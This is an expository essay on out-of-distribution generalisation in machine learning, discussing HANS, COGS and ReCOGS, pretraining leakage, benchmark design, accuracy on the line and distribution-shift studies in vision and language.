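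Someone who shares Geiger's concern could also object to the new test, because comparisons between numbers below 50 don't establish whether 64 is more than 71. A table-filling learner would therefore fail this test too. Adding examples from 60 to 79 would solve the problem for those numbers but not for the hundreds. No finite list of examples covers all the numbers, so at some point the learner has to assume that digits work the same way everywhere. The refined experiment can't settle whether it is reasonable to demand that assumption, but it shows that BERT made a similar assumption about verbs and not about numbers.

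### Four hundred swapped sentences

The same method suits BERT's trouble with word order on HANS, a challenge set built around sentence pairs that share words. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT had learned too little about sentence structure in pretraining, or had learned enough but failed to connect it with inference because MultiNLI contains so few examples where structure decides the answer.

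If BERT lacks the knowledge, it needs separate examples of each construction, probably many. But if only the connection is missing, a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

The researchers took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled each original and its swapped version as a pair in which the first sentence doesn't entail the second. Some of these labels were wrong, since if the buyer met the seller, the seller very likely met the buyer, but the errors did no visible harm. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to about 297,000 ordinary ones. With the largest set, BERT's accuracy rose from 28 to 73 percent on the HANS items where the first sentence contains all the words of the second but doesn't entail it. Its accuracy on ordinary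 MultiNLI items stayed at 84 percent.

With 405 pairs, BERT got every subject-object swap in HANS right, although those sentences used a different vocabulary from the added pairs. Its accuracy also rose on constructions that the added pairs didn't contain, from 41 to 89 percent on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", and from 33 to 83 percent on sentences with relative clauses. This is good evidence that BERT already encoded a fair amount about sentence structure and hadn't been using it. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels made no difference, so the improvement didn't come merely from learning that shared words can mislead.

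Passive sentences remained difficult for BERT. On pairs such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", accuracy reached only 13 percent with the swapped examples and 1 percent with added passive examples. Min and colleagues think BERT's pretraining may have left it weak on passives.

The HANS failure lay in both the data and the model. BERT relied on overlapping words because MultiNLI rewarded this and because BERT had no strong preference for using grammar, so changing either the examples or the learner helps. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) found that larger models are much less likely to rely on overlapping words, and they trace the difference to what the models acquire in pretraining. Longer fine-tuning also reduced this reliance.

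### The easy and the hard parts of COGS

Similar changes to the training data improve results on tests of compositionality. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* that simple changes to the SCAN training data allow standard networks to generalise almost perfectly from a word seen only in isolation. In COGS, where models translate English sentences into formulas, Kim and Linzen found that showing each key word 100 times instead of once improved all three of their networks, but only on sentences that put words in new roles within familiar structures.

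Failures on the new structures were harder to fix. Wu and colleagues started with deep nesting. To separate depth from length, they joined short training sentences together and renumbered the variables, which made the examples longer but no more deeply nested. Networks that had scored near zero on deeper nesting did much better after training with up to 3,072 of these examples, so most of that failure came from length.

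In the COGS training data, prepositional phrases such as "on the table" appear only in the object of a sentence, and the hardest part of the test puts them in the subject. Wu and colleagues doubted that this was fair, since a learner could reasonably infer that such phrases belong only in objects. They added a different kind of phrase to both subjects and objects in the training data, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". An LSTM's score on the hard sentences rose from 0 to 55 percent, and a transformer's rose to 25 percent. When the formulas also marked the new phrases the same way as prepositional phrases, the LSTM scored 89 percent and the transformer 83 percent.

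A revised benchmark, ReCOGS, applies these lessons. It numbers the variables at random instead of by word position, and its scoring accepts any consistent renaming of them. The training data include longer sentences made by joining shorter ones. In 5 percent of the training sentences with a prepositional phrase in the object, the object moves to the front, and some of these sentences also contain an "um", so the phrase appears in unusual positions. The transformer tested on ReCOGS still averaged only 4.5 percent on the hard sentences.

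Jabbar and colleagues asked why one part of this benchmark should be nearly impossible when another is easy. Their easy task concerns names. "Paula" appears in training only by itself, paired with its formula, and the test uses it in sentences such as "Paula painted a cake". On the original COGS, a small transformer trained from scratch scored 98 percent on names and 0 on prepositional phrases in subjects. On ReCOGS it scored 92 and 1. The researchers then changed the training data, or the model, to see what made the difference:

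| Change | Names as subjects (%) | Names as objects (%) | Phrases in subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 81 | 4 |
| "Paula" has a formula like a verb's | 3 | 19 | |
| No names as subjects in training | 22 | 40 | |
| No names as objects in training | 85 | 62 | |
| Training includes subjects with "beside" | | | 87 |
| Pretrained model (T5) | 96 | 91 | 76 |

(All of these are on ReCOGS. Blank cells are combinations that the researchers did not report.)

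They explain the success with names in two steps. The formula for "Paula" has the same form as the formula for every other name, so the network can group "Paula" with them. The other names occur as both subjects and objects, so the network then only has to process "Paula" in the same way.

The next two changes in the table each interfere with one of those steps. When the researchers gave "Paula" a formula with the same form as an intransitive verb's, accuracy on subjects fell from 92 to 3 percent. This shows that the network uses the form of the formula to classify words, but the change added a false clue as well as removing a true one, so the drop probably overstates how much the true clue contributed to accuracy. When the researchers removed every name from subject position in training, the network could still recognise "Paula" as a name but had no other name to copy as a subject, and accuracy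 on subjects fell to 22 percent.

Prepositional phrases have that second problem from the start. The network can recognise that "on the table" and "beside the table" are alike, but its training data contains no such phrase in a subject. The researchers also trained a small language model on the sentences alone, without formulas. They hid the preposition and measured how improbable the model's most likely candidate was. The average score was 0.89 in objects and 5.35 in subjects, with higher scores meaning lower probability. The difficulty therefore seems to begin with sentence structure, before the network has to work out any meaning.

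Adding training examples with "beside" phrases in the subject still leaves the network with no examples of subjects containing "in" or "on" phrases. The hard task then resembles the easy one, because the network can treat these phrases as it treats those with "beside", and its score rises from 4 to 87 percent. The pretrained T5 reached 76 percent without any added examples. Its pretraining data presumably included many sentences like "The cake on the table burned", though not their formulas.

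Jabbar and colleagues conclude that the hard task is ill-posed. They consider a task well-posed if clues in the training data lead to the intended answer, and ill-posed if no clues lead there or if different clues lead to different answers. The COGS training data support "these phrases can go anywhere" and "these phrases go only in objects" about equally, and a learner sensitive to what is missing from the data may prefer the second.

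One result in the table doesn't fit this account very well. The network still handled 62 percent of names as objects after training without any, though such examples are supposed to be essential. The researchers say they can't explain why removing subjects does more damage, even to names as objects, than removing objects does. A gap of this kind in the training data evidently makes the intended answer harder to reach, but not always impossible.

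Whether the failure lies in the data also depends on the learner, as it did for the table-filling baseline. Jabbar and colleagues suggest telling a model in advance that subjects and objects belong to the same category of phrase. A learner that assumes this could work out the answer from the original COGS data.

### What people do with the same gap

It would be odd to call the task ill-posed if people given such data generalised in the way the designers intended. Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, taught English-speaking adults an invented language with five shape names, two verbs and one adjective. Unlike in English, the verb comes first and the adjective follows its noun. Participants watched short videos, such as a star hitting a circle, and typed descriptions. During training, they saw the adjective used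 only with the object of a sentence.

In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". After 20 training examples, participants had to describe scenes where the shape doing the hitting was blue. Of the 68 participants whose data the researchers used, 26 had learned the language well enough to describe every repeated scene correctly. These 26 attached the adjective to the subject, as the researchers intended, in 88 percent of the new descriptions.

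The learners might simply have been following English, which allows "the blue star" anywhere in a sentence. The second experiment therefore used an adjective meaning that a shape cracked because of the collision. English can express such a result for the object of a verb, as in "The man wiped the table clean", but it has no parallel way to say that the wiping left the man exhausted. This time 55 of 112 people learned the language, and they produced the intended descriptions 68 percent of the time. About 47 percent of the learners always extended the adjective to subjects, and 13 percent never did. The researchers set the chance level at 50 percent, which favours the opposing view because people who type freely will rarely produce the right sentence by accident.

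Kim and Smolensky don't see the ambiguity of the training data as a defect. They consider it fair to test whether a model extends the pattern if the aim is human-like generalisation, because most people prefer to extend it.

Jabbar and colleagues reply that these adults had decades of experience with language, which gave them knowledge to draw on and practice in picking up patterns from a few examples, while a transformer trained only on COGS has neither. They also doubt that the second experiment rules out the influence of English. A participant who put the adjective on the subject may have meant "The broken circle hit the triangle", which is grammatical English.

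The two experiments also differ in scale, which counts in the networks' favour. The participants saw only 20 examples, so the absence of an adjective on the subject could easily have been an accident. COGS has 24,155 training examples, and none of them has a prepositional phrase in the subject. By the reasoning that applies to "asleep", a careful learner should take an absence on that scale much more seriously. The adults might also have become more cautious after thousands of sentences. People don't extend every pattern anyway. *Conservativity in the Scope of Phonological Generalization Learning*, a study from the University of Hong Kong, found that people were slow to extend newly learned sound patterns to unfamiliar kinds of word formation.

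In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed how to compare people and machines fairly. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises his proposal as limiting machines like humans, limiting humans like machines, and adapting the task to whoever is doing it. He also distinguished performance from competence, because someone may have an ability and still fail a test of it for an unrelated reason. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites this distinction along with work by Hu and Frank, who showed that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

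Kim and Smolensky removed one such demand by keeping a list of the words on the screen, because participants in early trials had forgotten them. ReCOGS removes a similar demand on networks by no longer requiring the exact variable numbers. Andrew Lampinen found that earlier researchers had given people instructions and practice with deeply nested sentences but had tested language models without either. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had.

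Each side's claim holds in part. Kim and Smolensky have shown that many adults resolve this sort of ambiguity as COGS expects, so a system meant to understand people ought to do so too. They tested an adjective instead of a prepositional phrase because only 10 percent of participants in a pilot with phrases learned the language. They haven't shown that anyone would reach the same answer from the COGS data alone, as a network trained from scratch must. Jabbar and colleagues concede that it is too early to say whether models generalise like people on such tasks.

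### Has a pretrained model already seen the answer?

Jabbar and colleagues recommend pretrained models for these tests because their situation is closer to an adult's. But pretraining may expose them to what the designer meant to hold back. The COGS training set never uses "hedgehog" as an object, but a model pretrained on a large part of the web has seen sentences about people feeding, photographing and rescuing hedgehogs. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare this to a classic experiment in which children hear "This is a wug" and have to say what two of them are called. If the experimenter used "slug" instead, a child who answered "slugs" might just be remembering the plural.

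One study replaced the key words in COGS with made-up strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining data. T5's accuracy fell from 83 percent to between 64 and 69 percent. It fell to between 6 and 32 percent when the replacements were brand-new symbols, which the model could not break into familiar pieces. With these symbols, a small T5 without pretraining scored 75 percent and a fully pretrained one scored 28 percent. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms that replacing the words lowers the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining.

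These drops are hard to interpret. The researchers also tested the replacement words in new sentences where each word kept its familiar position, so that nothing needed generalising. With the made-up strings, T5 scored 70 to 78 percent on these sentences, and 74 to 80 percent when the words moved to new positions. It had trouble with the strange words, but moving them did not lower its score further. With the new symbols, moving the words did lower the score, from 79 percent to 37 percent in the most favourable version. Pretraining therefore did inflate the original score, but how much of this came from T5 having already seen the words in the new positions during pretraining, and how much from its familiarity with the words, depends on which replacement one trusts.

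Leaked words can't explain the result on prepositional phrases, because the hard task doesn't depend on particular words, but leaked structures might. T5 has certainly read sentences with such phrases in the subject. Jabbar and colleagues accept this and argue that it does no harm as long as the model hasn't seen the formulas, which is a safe assumption because COGS appeared a year after T5. In their view, pretraining supplies the grammar, so the test can be mainly about meaning. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky want to know whether a learner can extend a rule to a position where it has seen no evidence for it, and the pretraining text makes the test unsuitable for that purpose. It is reasonable to measure either ability, but a single score can't measure both.

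Pretraining alone can't explain the 76 percent, though. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky report that T5 models of four sizes scored at most 5 percent on the new structures in the original COGS, and Wu and colleagues list a score of 0 for T5 on phrases in subjects. Those models were pretrained on the same sort of English. The success on ReCOGS must therefore come partly from its different notation, its more lenient scoring or its extra training sentences, and nobody has yet separated these from the effect of pretraining.

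Pretraining can also improve results without exposing a model to the test examples. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on program code, did much better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Their pretraining data can't have included the held-out English sentences. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse, so the benefit seems to come from something that languages and programs share.

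Leakage remains a problem for newer kinds of model. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (Peng, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of models that match pictures with captions, in which the researchers knew which combinations of objects and attributes had appeared in training. Accuracy fell steadily as more of the combinations were new.

### What a cure can prove

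If a model still fails after training on added examples, that is only weak evidence against the model, because the examples may have been too few or of the wrong kind. In the HANS experiment, adding passive examples did not improve BERT's performance on passive sentences, while adding examples with the subject and object swapped improved it a little and helped a great deal with other constructions. Researchers who had tried only passives would probably have concluded that BERT couldn't learn to use word order.

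Fixing a failure by adding training examples doesn't prove that the original test was unfair. Standard networks failed the provably fair test of Geiger and colleagues, but did much better on an ordinary random split, where every combination appeared in training. The extra examples were enough for these networks, but another learner might have managed without them. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, draw a similar distinction between what is sufficient and what is necessary, with feedback connections as their example. Earlier researchers had thought these connections essential for some kinds of visual reasoning. On COGS, Kim and Smolensky mention that models with explicit help in analysing sentence structure can already generalise adequately to phrases in new positions.

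Improvement after adding training examples does not show that the model has learned the general rule. BERT compared numbers almost perfectly until the numbers came from another range. The best check is to withhold one kind of example from both the original data and the additions, then test whether the model improves on that kind too. Min and colleagues did this when they trained BERT on sentences with swapped subjects and objects and tested it on relative clauses. A similar check could be run on the network that learned from "beside". Its score of 87 percent shows that it extended "in" and "on" to subjects, where it had seen "beside". A sentence such as "Emma gave the cat on the mat a cake" puts the phrase in a third position, where the network has seen no prepositional phrases. If it had learned that these phrases can go wherever a noun can, it should get that sentence right without more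 examples.

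## Whether better in-distribution tests would be enough

Many of the failures described so far began with how people collected the data. Crowdworkers used "not" when they needed a contradiction, and MultiNLI had hardly any examples in which word order mattered. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that researchers should collect better data and keep testing in-distribution. They accept that benchmarks are broken and that high-scoring systems fail on simple cases. But in their view, a hard OOD test set only guarantees that current models will score badly, and it "obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure".

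By 2021, models had approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. The organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, had to turn away most of the submitted tasks because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. Models soon reached the ceiling on the remaining eight. A benchmark in this state can't show that a new model is better than an old one, even when anybody can find examples that both get wrong.

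### Four requirements

The first of Bowman and Dahl's four criteria is validity. A clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task, so the test has to cover the full range of language that people use in the chosen domain. It also has to be free enough of artefacts that no system can get near human scores without the skill being tested. They think standard crowdsourcing, as used for SNLI, does poorly on this criterion because it produces many easy and repetitive cases.

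The labels must also be reliable. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have counted a burrito as a sandwich. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20 percent of the examples in several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. A model can learn from the training set which answer annotators usually give in such cases. It may then outscore any individual person without understanding the sentences any better, because the person reports only their own judgement.

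The third criterion is size. A few thousand difficult items are enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 81 percent. Bowman and Dahl say a benchmark needs about a hundred times as many to detect an improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent, which removes the same share of the remaining errors. Having ten people each spend 45 seconds labelling every one of 500,000 examples takes 62,500 hours and costs about $940,000 at $15 an hour. Writing the examples brings the total to more than a million dollars.

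Finally, a benchmark should not reward social biases, such as associating names typical of Black women less closely with the word "lawyer". For this they recommend extra test sets, built by experts, alongside the main one. These sets would not follow the distribution of the main data, so even in defending ordinary testing, they recommend some tests outside that distribution.

Bowman and Dahl limit their proposal to a specific task in a specific variety of language and subject area, and to a builder who is willing to collect whatever data the task requires. They set aside how much a model can learn from little data, which is what Linzen most wants to measure. Their argument also doesn't apply to the countries without poverty surveys, where models are used because data is lacking.

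### Different without being better

They mainly criticise adversarial filtering, in which a benchmark builder collects candidate items, runs an existing model on them and keeps the ones it gets wrong. The resulting benchmark is certain to be hard for that model, but it may be a poor way to compare that model with others.

Suppose an old model answers 900 of 1,000 candidate items correctly, and the benchmark's builder keeps only the 100 it missed. A new model also answers 900 correctly, but only 30 of its 100 mistakes are on the items the old one missed. On the filtered benchmark the old model scores 0 percent and the new one 70 percent, although they are equally accurate on the full set. The new model's other 70 mistakes are on items the builder discarded. Bowman and Dahl point out that this kind of filtering rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better".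 A researcher could do this deliberately by pretraining a model on text the old one never saw, so that the two would make different mistakes.

Filtering also removes the items that the old model answers correctly. If that model handles negation well, few items about negation will survive, and a later model could be worse at negation without scoring lower.

This objection has less force when the filtering model could not have the skill. Gururangan and colleagues, for example, removed the test items that a classifier got right without seeing the premise. Those items were answerable without inference, so removing them took away little evidence of inference. A full inference model, however, may get an item right because it has the skill. The objection also doesn't apply directly to HANS, since it was built around a suspected shortcut and includes as many items where the shortcut works as where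 it fails. Bowman and Dahl accept such sets for diagnosing particular faults but not for setting the direction of a whole field, because experts tend to write examples of the phenomena that experts already study.

### A valid test may not match the training data

A test set can be in-domain without being in-distribution. For example, a set of news articles and questions about them can be in the right domain but have a different distribution from the training set, because the people who wrote the training questions had their own habits. Bowman and Dahl suggest, among other things, letting experts add items to a crowdsourced test set where they see gaps in its coverage. If the training set stays the same, the improved test is out-of-distribution, and it may be a better sample of the task for that reason. Collecting more data in the old way would not have the same effect, because items that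 expose a shortcut, such as entailments containing "never", would remain just as rare.

To keep the test in-distribution, the builder has to improve the training data as well. Bowman and Dahl describe a Chinese inference dataset, OCNLI, whose makers paid crowdworkers a bonus for avoiding overused words. Better training data contains fewer shortcuts, and the resulting model is probably more useful. But the test no longer shows what the learner would have done if the shortcuts had been there, which is what someone comparing the assumptions of two learners needs to know. This loss doesn't matter to someone who wants the best possible system for reading contracts.

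Whether a good in-distribution test is enough for users is an empirical question. Bowman and Dahl expect a clear improvement on a valid benchmark to carry over to any other valid and reasonable test of the same task and domain. Computer vision researchers had already begun to collect evidence on a very similar claim.

### Accuracy on the line

A team led by Benjamin Recht built new test sets for two well-known collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models were still substantially less accurate on the new photographs, so small, unintended differences in how people assemble a dataset can matter a good deal. But the losses followed a very regular pattern, and models that scored higher on the old test also scored higher on the new one.

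In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far this regularity extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy under the shift against its in-distribution accuracy. If the shift made no difference, the points would lie on the diagonal. They mostly lay below it, close to a different straight line.

The axes use the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the number of standard deviations it corresponds to on a bell curve. Fifty percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. A small gain in accuracy therefore takes up more of the axis near 100 percent than near 50 percent. On a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a model with 84.1 percent accuracy on the ordinary test scores 75.8 percent under the shift, and one with 97.7 percent scores 91.9 percent.

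R² measures how well the line fits. A value of 1 means that the ordinary score determines the other score exactly, and 0 means that a straight line gives no help in predicting it. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Test under shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Same categories from another source | 0.991 |
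| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet photographs | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Random noise, the same in every direction | 0.44 |

The models included old methods, such as comparing a picture with its nearest neighbours, and the large networks of the time. On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it less data moved it along the line but not off it. The satellite result is perhaps the most surprising, because models lose so much accuracy on images from later years in that WILDS benchmark. The in-distribution score did not show this drop, but it ranked the models in almost the same order as their accuracy on the later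 images.

This goes well beyond what the theory of Ben-David and colleagues suggests. Their upper bound on the target error gives a tight prediction only if the two error rates are nearly equal, but Miller and colleagues found error rates that were far apart and still highly predictable.

Even when R² is very high, there can be differences between models that matter to a buyer. The plots range from weak old classifiers to the strongest networks, which makes a trend easy to see. Two good models that differ by half a point on the in-distribution test may easily swap ranks under the shift.

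### Why there might be a line at all

In a simple mathematical model from Miller and colleagues, each example is a point in d-dimensional space, and the two categories form round clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary through the origin. Its accuracy depends only on the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's width.

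The shift then changes the clouds. It multiplies the distance between their centres by α, multiplies their width by γ, and also pushes the two centres in opposite directions along a randomly chosen line. If the push is ignored, the ratio changes by a factor of α/γ for every classifier alike, so that

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the probit scale. That is a straight line with slope α/γ. The random push causes only a small deviation, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to the boundary. The possible deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

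Real photographs don't form round clouds, but the model correctly predicted that the line would break down if the shift changed the shape of the clouds instead of just their size. Ordinary random noise changes their shape because it adds the same amount of variation in every direction, whereas photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. When the researchers instead added noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

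The most important assumption for fairness is that the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift's direction, the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance can be far from linear. Adversarial filtering uses this kind of knowledge. An unintended change in the world can have the same effect if it happens to affect the clue the models rely on.

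### Equal scores and unequal models

Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on the tumour data in WILDS. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on new tissue from the training hospitals, accuracy at the unseen hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent. The variation remained when they averaged ten training runs for each model. Data augmentation, which artificially varies the training images, reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

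In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification: training produces models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently in use. It resembles the underdetermined answers in the ruler example. Several rules fit the training hospitals' slides, and small accidents of training determine which one a network learns. The same thing had already happened with language models. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of BERT on the same inference data, and the copies' scores were almost the same on MultiNLI but varied widely on HANS.

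These ties are a more basic problem for ordinary testing than a drop in the average. A larger or better in-distribution test cannot separate two models that have the same true accuracy on that distribution. A hospital could spend a million dollars on perfectly labelled slides from the original five hospitals, find that two detectors both score exactly 95 percent, and still install the one that performs no better than chance on its own slides. A small set of slides from its own laboratory would be more useful.

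### When can a shift expose a shortcut?

Some researchers took accuracy on the line as a reason not to worry much about shortcuts. If models that rely on shortcuts did badly under a shift, a better ordinary score should often go with a worse shifted score, but the plots mostly showed the two scores rising together. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) seemed to support this view. It compared nine training algorithms on seven collections of datasets, taking equal care with each, and found that ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training examples, did as well as the best methods designed for unfamiliar data.

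Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute both results to a fault in the tests. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a shorter treatment of the same idea, states the condition in words: the shortcut's connection with the answer must reverse in the test or become weak enough compared with the noise.

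An example with camels and cows shows why a little weakening isn't enough. In the training photographs, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Imagine that the shape of the head identifies the animal correctly in 80 percent of photographs, the shape of the legs also does so in 80 percent, and the background does so in 90 percent. Their errors are independent of each other. One model uses only the head, another only the background, and a third takes a majority vote of all three clues. The table gives their accuracy as the background becomes less reliable:

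| Background correct (%) | Head only (%) | Background only (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (as in training) | 80 | 90 | 92.8 |
| 70 | 80 | 70 | 86.4 |
| 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 67.2 |

(The vote is right whenever both body parts are, which happens 64 percent of the time. When exactly one of them is right, in another 32 percent of cases, the background decides.)

If the background still points to the right label 70 percent of the time, the test exposes the model that uses only the background. But the voting model also uses the background and still beats the model that ignores it. A benchmark with this shift would reward using the shortcut, and a training method that removed it would appear to make models worse. For the voting model to lose, the background has to point to the wrong label more often than the right one. How much weakening is "sufficient" therefore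 depends on which models one compares.

Reversing a correlation from the training data affects a model more than showing it an unfamiliar feature. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) illustrates this with hair colour, which should be irrelevant to the answer. A model trained only on pictures of people with black hair made less confident predictions for people with grey hair. When hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the test reversed the correlation, the model's predictions reversed too.

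Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears where their conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows a clear line does not meet them. They found that most of the leading OOD datasets they checked still show a clear line. Stanford HAI reports that these datasets came from WILDS and from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection, and that a further analysis of online comments found harmful shortcuts in text too. For new benchmarks, the researchers suggest looking for unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that broke an old connection.

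The inference works in only one direction. The absence of a line doesn't prove that a test exposes shortcuts, since random noise also weakened the line on CIFAR-10, for reasons related to the shape of the data. Someone who followed the advice to prefer benchmarks without a line could end up with a noisy test. They would still need to identify the shortcut and show that the test changes it.

Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" also depends on what it is used to test. The satellite benchmark has a very clear line, so by this standard it is a bad test of whether a model resists shortcuts, but it is still a good test of how much accuracy a model loses between 2013 and 2016. The finding does undermine a common use of such benchmarks, because a researcher who invents a method for ignoring shortcuts and sees no improvement on these benchmarks has learned very little about the method.

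### What an average can hide

A test set may contain several shifts at once. If a shortcut helps on most of the new photographs and hurts on some, models with higher in-distribution accuracy can still score higher on the set as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched test sets for subsets where this trend fails. In widely used benchmarks they found subsets, some containing more than half of the test set, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse.

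In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the data in a new setting.

The size of such a subset proves little by itself when a program has chosen the items. Suppose one model gets 900 of 1,000 items right and another gets 800, including 740 that both get right and 60 that only the weaker model does. On those 800 items, the weaker model scores 100 percent and the stronger one 92.5. Four fifths of the test set then favours the worse model, even if neither model relies on a shortcut. A version of Bowman and Dahl's complaint about filtering applies whenever someone picks items by looking at the models' answers.

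The stronger evidence is that the items in the subsets have something in common and that the reversal appears as a trend across many models. A hospital can act on failures that all involve, say, patients of one kind, but not on failures that have nothing in common except that good models got them wrong.

### Language tasks

Most of this evidence concerns images. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied language in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, using BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks and twenty datasets. For each task, they chose one large and varied dataset for training and three others for testing under distribution shift. They then varied the model's size, the length of training, the number of training examples and the share of the model's parameters that training could change, and plotted in-distribution scores against scores on the shifted datasets.

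The plots took different forms for different tasks:

- In recognising names, judging whether a review is positive or negative, and most tests of toxic comments, the points followed a rising line. It was less steep than the diagonal, so the gap between the two scores grew as models improved.
- In answering questions about a passage, the shifted score rose slowly at first and then much faster once the ordinary score had passed a certain point.
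- In natural language inference, the shifted score mostly fell at first and then rose, making a V.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the V arises because models of middling ability become good at an easier task that distracts from the intended one, such as detecting shared words, while stronger models learn to ignore it. If this is right, out-of-distribution performance can fall as the ordinary score rises for part of a model's development, then rise with it later. However, the V in their main example is shallow. A model that scored 89 percent on MultiNLI got 36 percent on the new test, where guessing among three answers would give about 33, so most of the change was close to chance level.

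One pair of datasets didn't fit any of these patterns. As models got better at recognising toxic comments in the ordinary test, they got steadily worse on AdvCivil, a set of comments that a program had altered to fool a model while preserving their meaning. The researchers think the alterations destroyed the clues that the better models depended on.

The tests in the main examples of the bent line and the V also consist of items that people wrote to fool a model. One would expect this if lines depend on a shift that has nothing to do with the models. But adversarial writing can't be the whole explanation, because the same patterns appeared on some tests that weren't adversarial.

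Yuan and colleagues also favoured datasets on which a model trained on the ordinary data lost the most accuracy. On sentiment classification, that model scored 91 percent on Amazon reviews, 89 percent on Yelp reviews and 50 percent on tweets. Their benchmark, BOSS, includes the tweets but not the Yelp reviews. It therefore shows how models can fail on data unlike their training data, but it makes such failures look more common than they are.

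Ordinary scores were least helpful for comparing models that had learned in different ways. Yuan and colleagues set a language model fine-tuned on each task's training data against text-davinci-003, a general model from OpenAI that saw only a few examples in its prompt:

| Task | Test | Fine-tuned model (%) | Prompted model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews (ordinary) | 90.9 | 84.6 |
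| Sentiment | Tweets | 49.9 | 68.9 |
| Inference | MultiNLI (ordinary) | 89.4 | 71.2 |
| Inference | Items written to fool a model | 36.2 | 50.9 |
| Questions | Wikipedia passages (ordinary) | 93.1 | 82.3 |
| Questions | Quiz questions with search results | 37.5 | 69.6 |
| Questions | News articles | 63.8 | 54.8 |

Anyone choosing by in-distribution scores would have picked the fine-tuned model every time, which would have been the wrong choice for tweets, adversarial items and quiz questions. These models are old, and the prompted one's pretraining data may have included some of the test data. But Miller and colleagues found something similar without using examples in a prompt. Models trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 could classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and they fell on a line closer to the diagonal than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. A model that wasn't trained on CIFAR-10 can't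 have learned the quirks of its training set, so it gains less from a test set that shares them.

### Where the ordinary score is a good guide

An in-distribution score is a reasonable basis for choosing between models trained on the same data by similar methods, if the new data differ in ways that have little to do with the cues the models use. Rebuilt test sets differ in this way, as do photographs of the same objects from another source and, probably, Yelp reviews given to models trained on Amazon reviews. In these cases Bowman and Dahl's advice is sound, and better labels and more test items will help people choose the better model.

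Even then, the score only ranks the models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues note in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that accuracy on the line is useful for selecting a model but doesn't reveal its accuracy under the shift without labelled data from the new setting. A clinic can't work out from a detector's rank whether the detector misses one tumour in twenty or one in four. Several methods are designed to predict accuracy from unlabelled data instead. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares them and finds that most do well on artificial distortions but generally fail on natural shifts.

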